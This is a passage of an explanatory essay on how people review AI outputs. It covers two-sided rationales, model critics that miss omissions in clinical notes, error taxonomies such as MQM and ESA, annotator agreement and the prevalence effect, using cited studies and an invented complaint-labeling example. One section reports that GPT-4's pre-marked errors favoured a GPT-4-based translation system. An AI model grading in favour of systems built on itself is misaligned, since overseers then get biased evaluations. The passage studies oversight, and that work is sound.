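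People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with a consistent explanation and 69.7% of those with a contradictory one, even though its figures refuted the answer. This is some evidence that reviewers read explanations critically. But they accepted about 73% with no explanation, so a contradiction mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation. The result rests on three questions, so it may also depend on how obvious those contradictions were. Software could look for contradictions before the reviewer sees the item, since finding two incompatible statements in one paragraph requires no knowledge of the subject.

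### Arguments for and against

When a reviewer has no source to consult, a two-sided rationale can at least give her possible arguments against the output. Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they knew the basic concepts, but they could rarely solve the problems. Each participant judged an AI system's answers to eight problems, four of which it had answered wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for each misjudgment.

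The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers, which came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each of the other four groups also saw one addition: the model's full chain of reasoning, a summary of it, a justification written afterwards by a second model, or that second model's reasons for and against the answer. For the two-sided version, the researchers prompted the second model to write up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect.

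| Shown with the answer | Accepted when correct | Detection rate | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

People who saw two-sided rationales caught the most errors, but Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only two-sided rationales improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a summary of the reasoning also accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Averaging the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted gives about 60% for both the full reasoning and the two-sided rationale.

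The differences in detection are also small for the size of the experiment. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points. Detection with the two-sided rationale was 7 points higher than with the answer alone, or one standard error, and 11 points higher than with the justification, or about one and a half, so either difference could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because half the problems were the same for everyone, and a single two-sided rationale that happened to expose an error could have helped the whole group.

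The other main conclusion, that displayed reasoning and justifications increase misplaced trust, has similar problems. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong (the last column of the table), was highest for people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but that applies to every group. Full reasoning raised the acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and did not change the detection rate. Only the justification lowered it, by about 4 points, which is well within the range of chance.

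The idea may still be sound. Irons and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking experiments in which showing people the case for and against a claim reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. The figures from the examination problems are in the same direction, but they are too weak to add much support.

Familiarity with the problem seems to have mattered, though these groups were very small. Among people who might have solved a problem given more time, those with a two-sided rationale judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for those with the answer alone. Among people who said they knew the solution immediately, those with the rationale did worse, at 61.5% compared with 80.0%. Perhaps the arguments against the answer made them doubt something they had right. The complaint reviewer can usually work out the label herself from two sentences of text, so she resembles the second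 group more than the first, and a two-sided rationale might not help her much.

### Objections that are only possible

Two-sided rationales have a weakness, which is that the model must write an objection even when it has no valid one. Palod and colleagues give an example in which the AI correctly answered a problem about an integral. The reasons for the answer work through the calculation. The reasons against it describe mistakes that somebody could have made, such as one step giving a different result if its value were −1 instead of 1. The calculation shows that the value is 1, so the objection doesn't identify an actual fault.

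A reviewer can learn to distinguish specific objections from vague ones. She can check the complaint for the words quoted in "The customer writes 'you didn't charge me twice'", but "The model may have overlooked a negation" would fit thousands of complaints and doesn't help her judge this one. If the two-sided rationales for wrong labels contain specific objections and those for correct labels contain only vague ones, she can use the objections to tell the labels apart. If every rationale contains a vague doubt, she will either reject too many labels or stop reading the objections.

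Giving both sides equal space also suggests that they are about equally likely to be right. That was true in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong. But in the batch of complaints, 49 labels in 50 are correct, so a reviewer who took each pair of arguments at face value would greatly overestimate the chance of an error.

### Critiques and false faults

A critique presents only the case against an output. A second model receives the input, the output and a prompt to look for problems, and returns a list of suspected faults, a verdict or a score. Unlike a model writing a two-sided rationale, it can return nothing if it finds no problems. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, notes from a stronger model beside doubtful claims helped other models judge answers.

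Critics also report faults that aren't there. Suppose a critic comments on 70% of the wrong complaint labels and 10% of the correct ones. In a random sample of 300, it will produce about four critiques of wrong labels and 29 of correct ones. The reviewer has to reread a complaint for every critique, and seven times out of eight the label is correct.

Telling a critic to look harder can produce more false alarms without making it better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested two prompts on 300 medical texts that physicians had labeled, about half of which contained one wrong statement. The prompts were identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete. Adding that question raised the share of faulty texts the model flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of correct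 texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both versions flagged 10% of the correct texts, the two caught the same share of faulty ones.

A critic's silence can mislead the reviewer too. Suppose the complaint reviewer catches 60% of errors unaided. With critiques, she catches 90% of the errors that the critic points out, but she relaxes when it finds nothing and catches only 30% of the rest. If *h* is the share of errors that the critic points out, her detection rate is

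$$d = 0.9h + 0.3(1 - h),$$

which is higher than 60% only if *h* is more than one half. These numbers are invented, and how far reviewers relax is a question for experiments. But under assumptions like these, a critic that finds a third of the errors leaves the reviewer worse off than no critic at all, even if everything it points out is true.

### What model critics overlook

The kind of error matters as much as the critic's overall hit rate. Fox and colleagues studied critics of clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up for the doctor. In a companion study of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, they verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes. Three published audits by other researchers found that 54% to 86% of all errors were omissions, meaning facts from the consultation that the note should contain but doesn't.

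To test whether a model can detect omissions, the researchers needed notes that were certain to be missing a known fact. They listed the facts that each transcript established, repaired the note until it contained them, and then removed one. Removing a fact was difficult because almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of one failed. The final test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 complete notes.

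They then had a GPT-family model judge the notes under eight designs, which varied in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the model rated the flawed note worse than the complete version in 79% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the design and counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Even the best design did little better than chance when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

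A reviewer never has the complete twin, so the flags on single notes matter more in practice. The table shows three of the eight designs and two methods that worked better:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything in the note supported? (yes or no) | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Is it supported and complete? (yes or no) | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Is it supported and complete? (average of eight scores) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
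| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. The yes-or-no question about completeness would flag 326 notes, of which 40 really have an omission, which is hardly better than picking notes at random. Checking facts one by one would flag about 49 notes, half of them with an omission.

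Fox and colleagues think that asking "is anything missing?" fails because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. The model can compare a false statement about a penicillin allergy with the transcript, but if the note never mentions the allergy, the model first has to identify it from the transcript. The successful methods instead list the facts the transcript establishes and then ask about each one, for example whether the note records the allergy. In further tests, the list accounted for about a third of the improvement and the separate yes-or-no checks for the rest. Software that rewrites prompts automatically produced the single prompt and arrived at the same procedure without the researchers suggesting it, which makes their explanation more convincing.

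There are reasons to be careful with the exact figures. The eight designs ran with the model's reasoning switched off and a tight limit on answer length, as a company might do to save money. A Gemini-family model given one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones, but it couldn't run without reasoning, so the difference could come from the model or the reasoning. It still caught additions and alterations far more reliably than omissions. The researchers settled the flagging rules for the two better methods after seeing results, and none of the thresholds from the test carried over to real notes from commercial scribes, so anyone who uses the methods has to adjust the thresholds on their own notes. The researchers also have a stake in the results because they run a judge of this kind in production. They included it in the test, and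 it scored 52% on omissions in the comparison of twins.

Neither of the better methods can find an omission when the fact still appears in another section. In one test note that recorded an examination finding twice, the researchers deleted it from the examination section but left a reference to it in the doctor's conclusions, and every judge passed the note. The judges were right as the check is written, because the fact does appear, but a doctor who looks for it under "examination" won't find it.

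Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions in AI-drafted messages about as often as factual errors. But using a critic may make reviewers read less carefully. If a clinician behaves like the invented complaint reviewer and catches 60% of omissions unaided, a critic that flags 36.9% of them would lower her detection rate to about 52%. If she kept looking as carefully as before for omissions the critic hadn't flagged, her rate would instead rise to 71%.

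## How error taxonomies direct a reviewer's search

Model judges found more omissions in clinical notes when they worked through specific questions than when they were asked only whether anything was missing. An error taxonomy can give a human reviewer specific questions too. When she checks a complaint label, she can ask whether the customer denies the event the label names, or whether the codebook has a narrower category that fits, instead of asking only whether the label is wrong.

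### Making a list of error types

Suppose the company wants a taxonomy of errors in its complaint labels. The people writing it should start without a list of categories, read several dozen wrong labels, and briefly note what went wrong with each. A random sample of 300 complaints contains only about six wrong labels. The thousand complaints tagged "negation" contain 110, and the company has reason to check all thousand anyway. A taxonomy based only on these would cover misread negations well and other errors badly, so the writers also need wrong labels from the untagged complaints.

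They then group similar notes and give each group a name. A first draft might have the types "wrong category", "category too broad" and "label rests on a passing mention". But nearly every error fits "wrong category", so that type doesn't help anyone find errors or fix their cause. Splitting it up might give this list:

| Error type | Definition | Boundary case |
|---|---|---|
| Denied event | The label names something the customer says did not happen. | "Nobody warned me about the second charge" denies the warning, not the charge. |
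| Passing mention | The label names something the customer mentions but doesn't complain about. | If the customer also wants it put right, use "lesser issue". |
| Lesser issue | The customer has several complaints and the label names a less important one. | The main issue is the one the customer asks the company to fix, even if it comes last. |
| Too broad | The label is true, but the codebook has a narrower one that fits. | If the narrower one covers only half the complaint, the broad label is correct. |
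| Confused neighbor | The label belongs to a similar category whose definition the complaint doesn't meet. | A parcel that never came is a "missing delivery", however long the customer waited. |
| Other | The label is wrong for another reason, which the reviewer writes down. | Use only after ruling out the other five. |

The complaint about the cancelled plan fits two of these types. The customer denies a double charge this month but implies earlier ones with "makes a change", so one reviewer might choose "denied event" and another "passing mention". A rule would settle this, such as using the first type on the list that fits.

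To find other unclear definitions, the company can have two reviewers independently sort the same 50 wrong labels. Suppose they agree on 38, or 76%. They would agree on some by chance, and Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e},$$

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If *A*ₑ is 22%, kappa is 0.69. The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the score. If eight of the 12 disagreements are between "passing mention" and "lesser issue", the company should rewrite or merge those two definitions and repeat the test on new labels. The reviewers know from the start that all 50 labels are wrong, so the test measures how well they sort errors, not how well they find them.

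Some disagreement will remain because the task itself is ambiguous. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from this ambiguity. They consider labels on an ordered scale, and distinguish errors of one level from errors of two or more, which suggest a misunderstanding of the concept. Two experts who did not help create the reference labels annotate a sample using the model's instructions. If *h* is the experts' error rate and *m* the model's, the share of labels that are wrong because of the task is

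$$\frac{h}{h+m} \times m.$$

For example, suppose the model also rated each complaint's urgency from 1 to 5 and was off by one level in 10% of cases, compared with 6% for the experts. The formula attributes 3.75 of the model's 10 percentage points to the task and 6.25 to the model. If the experts' rate were also 10%, the formula would still attribute half the errors to the model, even though the model did no worse than the experts. The split therefore seems more like a convention than a measurement, and comparing the two error rates directly may be just as informative.

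A carefully developed list of error types doesn't guarantee good reviewing. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel highlights that a language model had written from longer descriptions. They inspected the outputs and settled on three error types: information that isn't in the description, information taken out of context and information that contradicts the description. They ran three pilot studies and then had 124 crowdworkers mark errors in 496 highlights. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and when experts examined 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a statement in a long description marked it as an error. If so, the workers had trouble searching the source, which a list of error types doesn't make easier.

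### Where to look and what to look for

A phenomenon tag helps the company decide which complaints to open, and an error type gives the reviewer something specific to check in each one. When a complaint is tagged "negation", she can find each negative word and work out what it denies. When it is tagged "several issues", she would identify what the customer wants fixed and compare that with the label.

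These pairings are only a starting point. A complaint with a negation can have too broad a label, and a customer can deny an event without using a negative word, as in "The second charge turned out to be a false alarm". If the reviewer stops after the check that matches the tag, she will miss such errors.

Translation evaluators use lists of phenomena to design tests. The annual machine translation conference, WMT (2026), considered formal and informal address, glossaries, structured files and expressive spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu" for its 2026 competition. Each needs a different check. A program can test whether a translated data file still has a valid format, but someone has to read the translation to judge whether it keeps the writer's enthusiasm.

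### A scored translation

Translation evaluators often record errors using the MQM taxonomy, which users can shorten or extend for their own purposes, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). The annotator marks a span of text and gives it a category and a severity. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) convert these marks into a score with the standard formula, which counts 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error and 0.1 for each punctuation error.

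Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, give an example that shows how this works. The English sentence is "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." The German translation has "Kohlköpfe" (cabbages) for collards and "Schmalz" (lard) for chard. An MQM annotator might record the errors like this:

| Span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlköpfe | Accuracy: mistranslation | Minor | 1 |
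| Schmalz | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Total | | | 6 |

The severities in the table are a matter of judgment. Confusing cabbages with collards is the less severe error because the plants are related, whereas lard is not something anyone could transplant. If the annotator considered both errors major, the score would be 10.

The weights are also a matter of choice, since nothing about translation makes one major error exactly as bad as five minor ones. A company could base severities on how much the errors harm its business, as Schmidtová and colleagues did for the 60 passages their experts examined. Of these, 32 had no error, and they rated the business impact of the rest as low for 13, medium for 13 (customers might complain) and high for two (customers would probably ask for compensation or the company's reputation could suffer).

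Kocmi and colleagues point out other drawbacks of adding up points. A text with two major errors scores 10 points, but it scores 20 if it appears twice in a row, although its quality hasn't changed. One mistake can also count twice. In another of their examples, the translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data instead of the one for going in. The wrong verb also requires the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two spans.

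### Marking errors without naming them

Kocmi and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark each error as minor or major without giving it a category, and use a special tag for missing content. They then score the whole translation from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view, and the translation with cabbages and lard got 17.

The researchers compared ESA with MQM on English texts and 13 German versions of each, 12 by machines and one by a human translator. The typical annotator spent 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both methods ranked about 95% of pairs of translators in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation. ESA also doesn't require specialists trained in MQM, whom the researchers paid twice the usual hourly wage.

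WMT has since adopted ESA widely. According to *In the Blind* (2026), WMT's 2026 human evaluation produced 561,481 uncategorized error spans from 48 translation systems. The spans are enough to rank the systems, but someone would have to sort them to tell whether a system mostly mistranslates words or mostly leaves them out.

A company that wants to repair its system needs error categories, but it can assign them after the review. In the complaint example, the reviewer could mark labels only as right or wrong, and the colleague who checks her roughly 18 flags could categorize the real errors. This takes very little time when errors are rare, but the reviewer then searches without the list of categories.

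### How far annotators agree

Almaghout and colleagues measured how well annotators agree with each other when they use MQM. In their data, three rounds of annotators had independently marked the same English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. They also ran four language models on the same texts. The table gives F1 scores. A score of 1 means that two sets of marks match completely, and two spans count as matching if they share at least one character.

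| What had to match | Two human rounds | Human round and model |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Inconsistency | 0.08 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Agreement was usually lower for rare categories, but rarity can't be the only reason. Awkward wording was one of the most common categories, yet people agreed on it less often than on the much rarer category of faulty character encoding (0.28). Awkwardness is partly a matter of taste, so it is harder to identify than garbled characters. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, mostly with reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may do better.

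An F1 score of 0.51 can be read as a rough detection rate. Suppose every mark is a real error, all errors are equally easy to find, and two annotators independently find shares *d*₁ and *d*₂ of them. The second annotator will then have marked a share *d*₂ of the first one's errors, and the first a share *d*₁ of the second one's. F1 averages these two shares, so 0.51 would mean that each annotator finds about half of the errors. If some errors are easier to find, both annotators will tend to find those, and the true detection rate will be lower than 0.51.

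Missed errors are part of the problem. In *MQM Re-Annotation (2025)*, a second expert could delete, change or add to a finished set of marks, and most of the improvement came from finding errors the first annotator had missed. But annotators also mark things that aren't errors, and this lowers agreement too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked six types of error in texts that models had written from data such as weather forecasts. The researchers examined 108 of these marks and considered 49 correct, 4 partly correct and 31 wrong. Another 17 identified a real problem but gave it the wrong type, and 7 were undecidable.

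The six language models in that comparison did about as well as the crowdworkers. The researchers judged 49.5% of the models' 216 marks correct, compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks. The comparison is rough because half of the models' marks came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles, and the models are now more than a year old. Like the crowdworkers, the models often found a real problem but chose the wrong error type, for example by labeling a contradiction "incoherent".

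Reviewers can disagree about error types even when there are only three. In the hotel study, the F1 score between two groups of crowdworkers on longer descriptions was 0.34 when their marks only had to overlap, and 0.20 when the error types also had to match. On shorter descriptions, the score fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier judgments. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to repeat their work after two months, the annotators marked an overlapping error in only 29% of cases, and an overlapping error of the same category in 19%. A count of errors by category can therefore change noticeably between reviews, even when the same reviewer checks the same outputs.

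### Whether categories raise the detection rate

Low agreement would matter less if having a list helped reviewers notice more errors. Kocmi and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They planted obvious errors among the translations by replacing a few words with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators using MQM marked 76% of these errors, and annotators using ESA marked 56%.

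The categories may not explain the difference. All the MQM annotators were professionals experienced in the method, while the ESA annotators were translators or bilingual speakers. ESA annotators could also lower a translation's score without marking the error. They scored the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM, so they seem to have noticed many errors they didn't mark.

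The number of errors marked depended far more on the annotators than on whether they used categories. Two groups using ESA marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment, and the researchers' MQM group marked 0.53. Annotators in the earlier MQM evaluation of the same translations had marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences between the annotators. They also suspect that some MQM annotators skip minor errors to avoid classifying them, in which case categories would lower the detection rate.

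Software inspection offers a more direct test, because researchers have compared reviewers who use a checklist of likely defects with reviewers who read the code however they like. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers worked from different places using shared software. Those with a checklist found about 35% of the defects and those without one found about 43%, but this difference wasn't significant, and neither were the differences in effort or false alarms. The study gives no sign that the checklist helped, though it doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well.

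Earlier experiments cited in that study suggest the same thing. Lanubile and Visaggio found no difference between teams that inspected software requirements with and without a checklist. Another experiment, on design diagrams, compared checklists with perspective-based reading, where each reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document. Reviewers found 70% of the defects with checklists and 69% with perspective-based reading, and checklists took longer. That experiment had no group reading freely, so it can't show whether either method helped.

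Results for modern code review, where developers check each other's changes, are a little more favorable but weaker. *Less is More* (2022), a study of how to help reviewers find security flaws, cites an experiment in which checklists seemed to help students work through a review. It also cites a moderate association between completing a security checklist during development and the vulnerabilities reported later. Teams that complete checklists may be more careful in other ways, so this association doesn't show that the checklist prevented vulnerabilities. According to the paper, no earlier study was known to have tested security checklists in security-focused reviews.

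Detailed definitions seem to matter, at least for language models. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, Llama 3.3 marked more errors per text (3.4 instead of 2.4), but its F1 score against the researchers' own marks fell from 0.20 to 0.11. DeepSeek-R1's score fell less, from 0.25 to 0.20. Good definitions may also reduce false alarms among human reviewers, though none of these experiments tested that.

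The case that taxonomies improve detection is therefore weak. Category names such as "accuracy" and "style" give a reviewer little to do that she wouldn't do anyway. A question such as "does the customer say this event happened?" might help more, because it sends her back to particular words. The inspection results are a reason to test such questions before relying on them. The company could plant known errors and compare reviewers with and without the questions.

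### Errors marked in advance

A model can also apply the taxonomy first and show the reviewer its marks. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested this with the same English-to-German translations. GPT-4 marked suspected errors and their severity, and professional translators removed, changed or added marks before scoring each translation.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
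|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Hidden errors marked | 56% | 71% |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, mainly because each segment had more marks. The time per segment fell by only 10%. GPT-4 suggested 1.51 errors per segment. If annotators kept about 84% of these, the rate the researchers measured in one part of the data, more than three quarters of the final marks came from GPT-4.

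Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. The hidden errors were again random words, which the researchers made sure the AI left unmarked. Annotators with AI marks still found more of these errors than those without marks. They also became more skeptical after seeing such a miss, accepting 73% of the AI's marks in the next document, compared with 84% in the one before. They made about as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning.

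This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out overreliance on ordinary errors. Random words inserted mid-sentence are much easier to spot than a subtle mistranslation. The annotators with and without AI marks were also different people. By another measure, those with AI marks did worse, scoring the damaged translation below the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without. A steady number of changes could mean that annotators relied on the AI too much from the start. When GPT-4 marked nothing, annotators added nothing in 88% of cases. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the AI missed few errors, but annotators who assumed that unmarked translations had no errors would have behaved the same way.

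The marks also reflected the model's bias toward systems built on it. Annotators who saw the AI marks ranked a GPT-4-based translation system first, as GPT-4 did on its own, whereas the earlier MQM evaluation had ranked the human translator first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest having a different model make the marks.

Later work suggests that marking errors in advance is useful but saves less time than the figure per error implies. Almaghout and colleagues report that in the re-annotation experiments, starting from a model's marks improved quality and reduced annotation time by up to 12%. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional translators corrected machine translations with suspected errors highlighted. The effect of the highlights depended on the language, the type of text and how fast the translator worked. Highlights made by people were little better than automatic ones,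 so making the marks more accurate may not be the most important improvement to such tools.

Automatic systems are still poor at locating errors. Almaghout and colleagues report that at WMT in 2025, the best systems reached an F1 score of only 9% to 13% for identifying the exact characters in error, compared with 47% for human annotators. They also found that at least 80% of the positions their models gave for errors didn't match the words the models had quoted. A tool that highlighted text by those positions would direct the reviewer to the wrong words, so it should search for the quoted words instead.

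### Errors that the list or the tags miss

A reviewer who works through the first five error types may accept a label that is wrong in some other way. Suppose the company drops the category "app crash" but the model keeps using it. The label describes the complaint accurately and none of the five types applies, so only "other" covers the error. Human annotators agreed on "other" errors with an F1 score of just 0.02 in the data from Almaghout and colleagues, so reviewers can't rely on a catch-all type to collect everything the list leaves out. Regularly reading the notes under "other" would at least show when several similar errors need a new type.

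Lists of spans also work badly for errors without a location. Kasner and colleagues advise using other methods for omissions and overall style. A translation can also be wrong as a whole when every sentence in it is accurate. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that around 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic at WMT 2025 were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators consistently scored these translations zero, while all four models tended to score them highly, even though they were instructed to give zero to any translation in the wrong variant.

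If the same model writes both the labels and the phenomenon tags, a tag may be missing where the label is wrong. A model that overlooks the word "didn't" may choose the wrong label and also leave out the tag "negation". Suppose this happened with 40 of the 90 wrong labels among the untagged complaints. A reviewer who checked every tagged complaint would never see those 40, and the company would think it had dealt with its negation problem. Searching for words such as "not", "never" and "didn't" would find many of them, because the search doesn't depend on how the model read the complaint.

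### Three hundred items in twelve categories

Dividing a sample by category makes the results more specific but much less certain. Suppose the codebook has 12 complaint categories and the company checks 25 labels in each, or 300 in all. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in one category, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 11%. For a reviewer who detects 60% of errors, the bound is about 19%. The company would have to check about 100 labels per category, or 1,200 in all, to lower the bound to 3% with a perfect reviewer.

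Small groups also produce false patterns. If the true error rate is 2% in every category, about seven of the 12 will show no errors at all. There is about a two in three chance that at least one will show two or more errors, an apparent error rate of 8% or higher. A manager reading these results would probably see good and bad categories where there was no difference. Before changing anything, the company should check a fresh sample from the category that looks worst.

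Error types require a different calculation because only wrong labels have an error type. If a random sample of 300 labels contains no "denied event" errors, the upper bound for that type is 1% of all labels, or 100 in the batch of 10,000, again assuming a perfect reviewer.

### Repairing a shared cause

When many errors are of one type, they may share a cause that the company can fix once. Suppose a reviewer finds 33 wrong labels among 300 complaints tagged "negation", and 24 of them involve denied events. The thousand tagged complaints should then contain about 80 errors of this type. The company adds an instruction to the prompt, with examples of customers denying an event, and has the model label all the tagged complaints again. If this corrects 60 errors and makes five correct labels wrong, the number of wrong labels in the batch falls from 200 to 145. The reviewer, who catches 60% of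 the errors she sees, would have to open about 5,000 random complaints to correct 60 errors by hand.

The Egyptian Arabic translations are an example of such a cluster. Correcting them one by one would mean rewriting more than half. If the systems used the wrong variant because their instructions were unclear, clearer instructions could prevent most of the errors at once, though they wouldn't help a system that can't write Egyptian Arabic.

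An error type describes what went wrong but doesn't prove why, so the company has to test the repair. The new instruction might lead the model to treat every "didn't" as a denial, including the one in "You charged me twice and didn't refund me", where "duplicate charge" is correct. The reviewer can check every label that changed, probably fewer than a hundred. That check can miss errors the repair failed to fix, so she also needs a new random sample of the tagged complaints.

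## Rare errors and the reviewer's attention

After a repair cuts the number of wrong labels from 200 to 145, about one complaint in 70 will have a wrong label, instead of one in 50. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, so the reviewer may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### How rarity affects misses

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a task that resembled airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments found the same pattern in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence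 effect* (2025).

Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a news report, describes how researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, although a test session may differ from clinical work in other ways.

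The prevalence effect also seems to apply separately to each kind of target. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analyzed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see. If the complaint reviewer detected only 27% of the dangerous-product reports filed under general feedback, which make up one label in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one in 300 items would fall from 16% to 8%.

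### A threshold that moves

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart from how much evidence they require before reporting a target. Suppose the reviewer could rate how suspicious each complaint's label looks as a number. These numbers average 0 for correct labels and *s* for wrong ones, and both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. She marks a label as wrong when its number exceeds her threshold.

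The distance *s* is her sensitivity, which psychologists usually write as *d′*. With detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, it is

$$s = z(d) - z(f),$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For her usual rates of 60% and 5%, that gives 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, with the threshold at 1.64. The table shows what happens in a random sample of 300 complaints, six of them with wrong labels, if she moves only her threshold.

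| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 83% | 17% | 1.0 | 50 | 51 |
| 1.64 | 60% | 5% | 2.4 | 15 | 17 |
| 2.50 | 27% | 0.6% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 6 |

She is equally good at telling wrong labels from correct ones in all three rows. The strictest threshold produces the fewest mistakes, so a reviewer who simply wants to be right as often as possible has a good reason to adopt it. If *p* is the share of wrong labels and one missed error costs as much as *m* false alarms, the best threshold is

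$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p}{m\,p}.$$

When half the labels are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer's best threshold for flagging a label is 0.95. When 2% are wrong, the threshold rises to 3.0, and she catches only 14% of the errors. At that error rate, it returns to 0.95 if a missed error is as bad as 49 false alarms. A company that wants a high detection rate therefore has to tell her how much worse it considers a missed error than a false alarm.

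Experiments confirm that rarity mostly changes the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of them between targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time and targets that appeared about half the time. The threshold was much stricter when targets were rare (standardized difference 1.80), while sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small experiments found larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible results also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

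People may also stop searching sooner when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a model in which a second threshold sets how long someone looks before deciding there is nothing to find. Its results supported this in only one of two experiments. In a spot-check, early stopping would matter most for long documents, where the reviewer can give up before reaching the passage that contradicts the output.

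### Fatigue, overreliance and knowing the odds

Fatigue should make reviewing worse as a session goes on, whereas rarity can affect even a fresh reviewer. Fatigue may also make a reviewer less able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, so that she misses more errors without raising fewer false alarms. The prevalence effect doesn't depend on a momentary lapse of attention either. Older vigilance experiments used brief signals, but in screening the image stays in view until the reviewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

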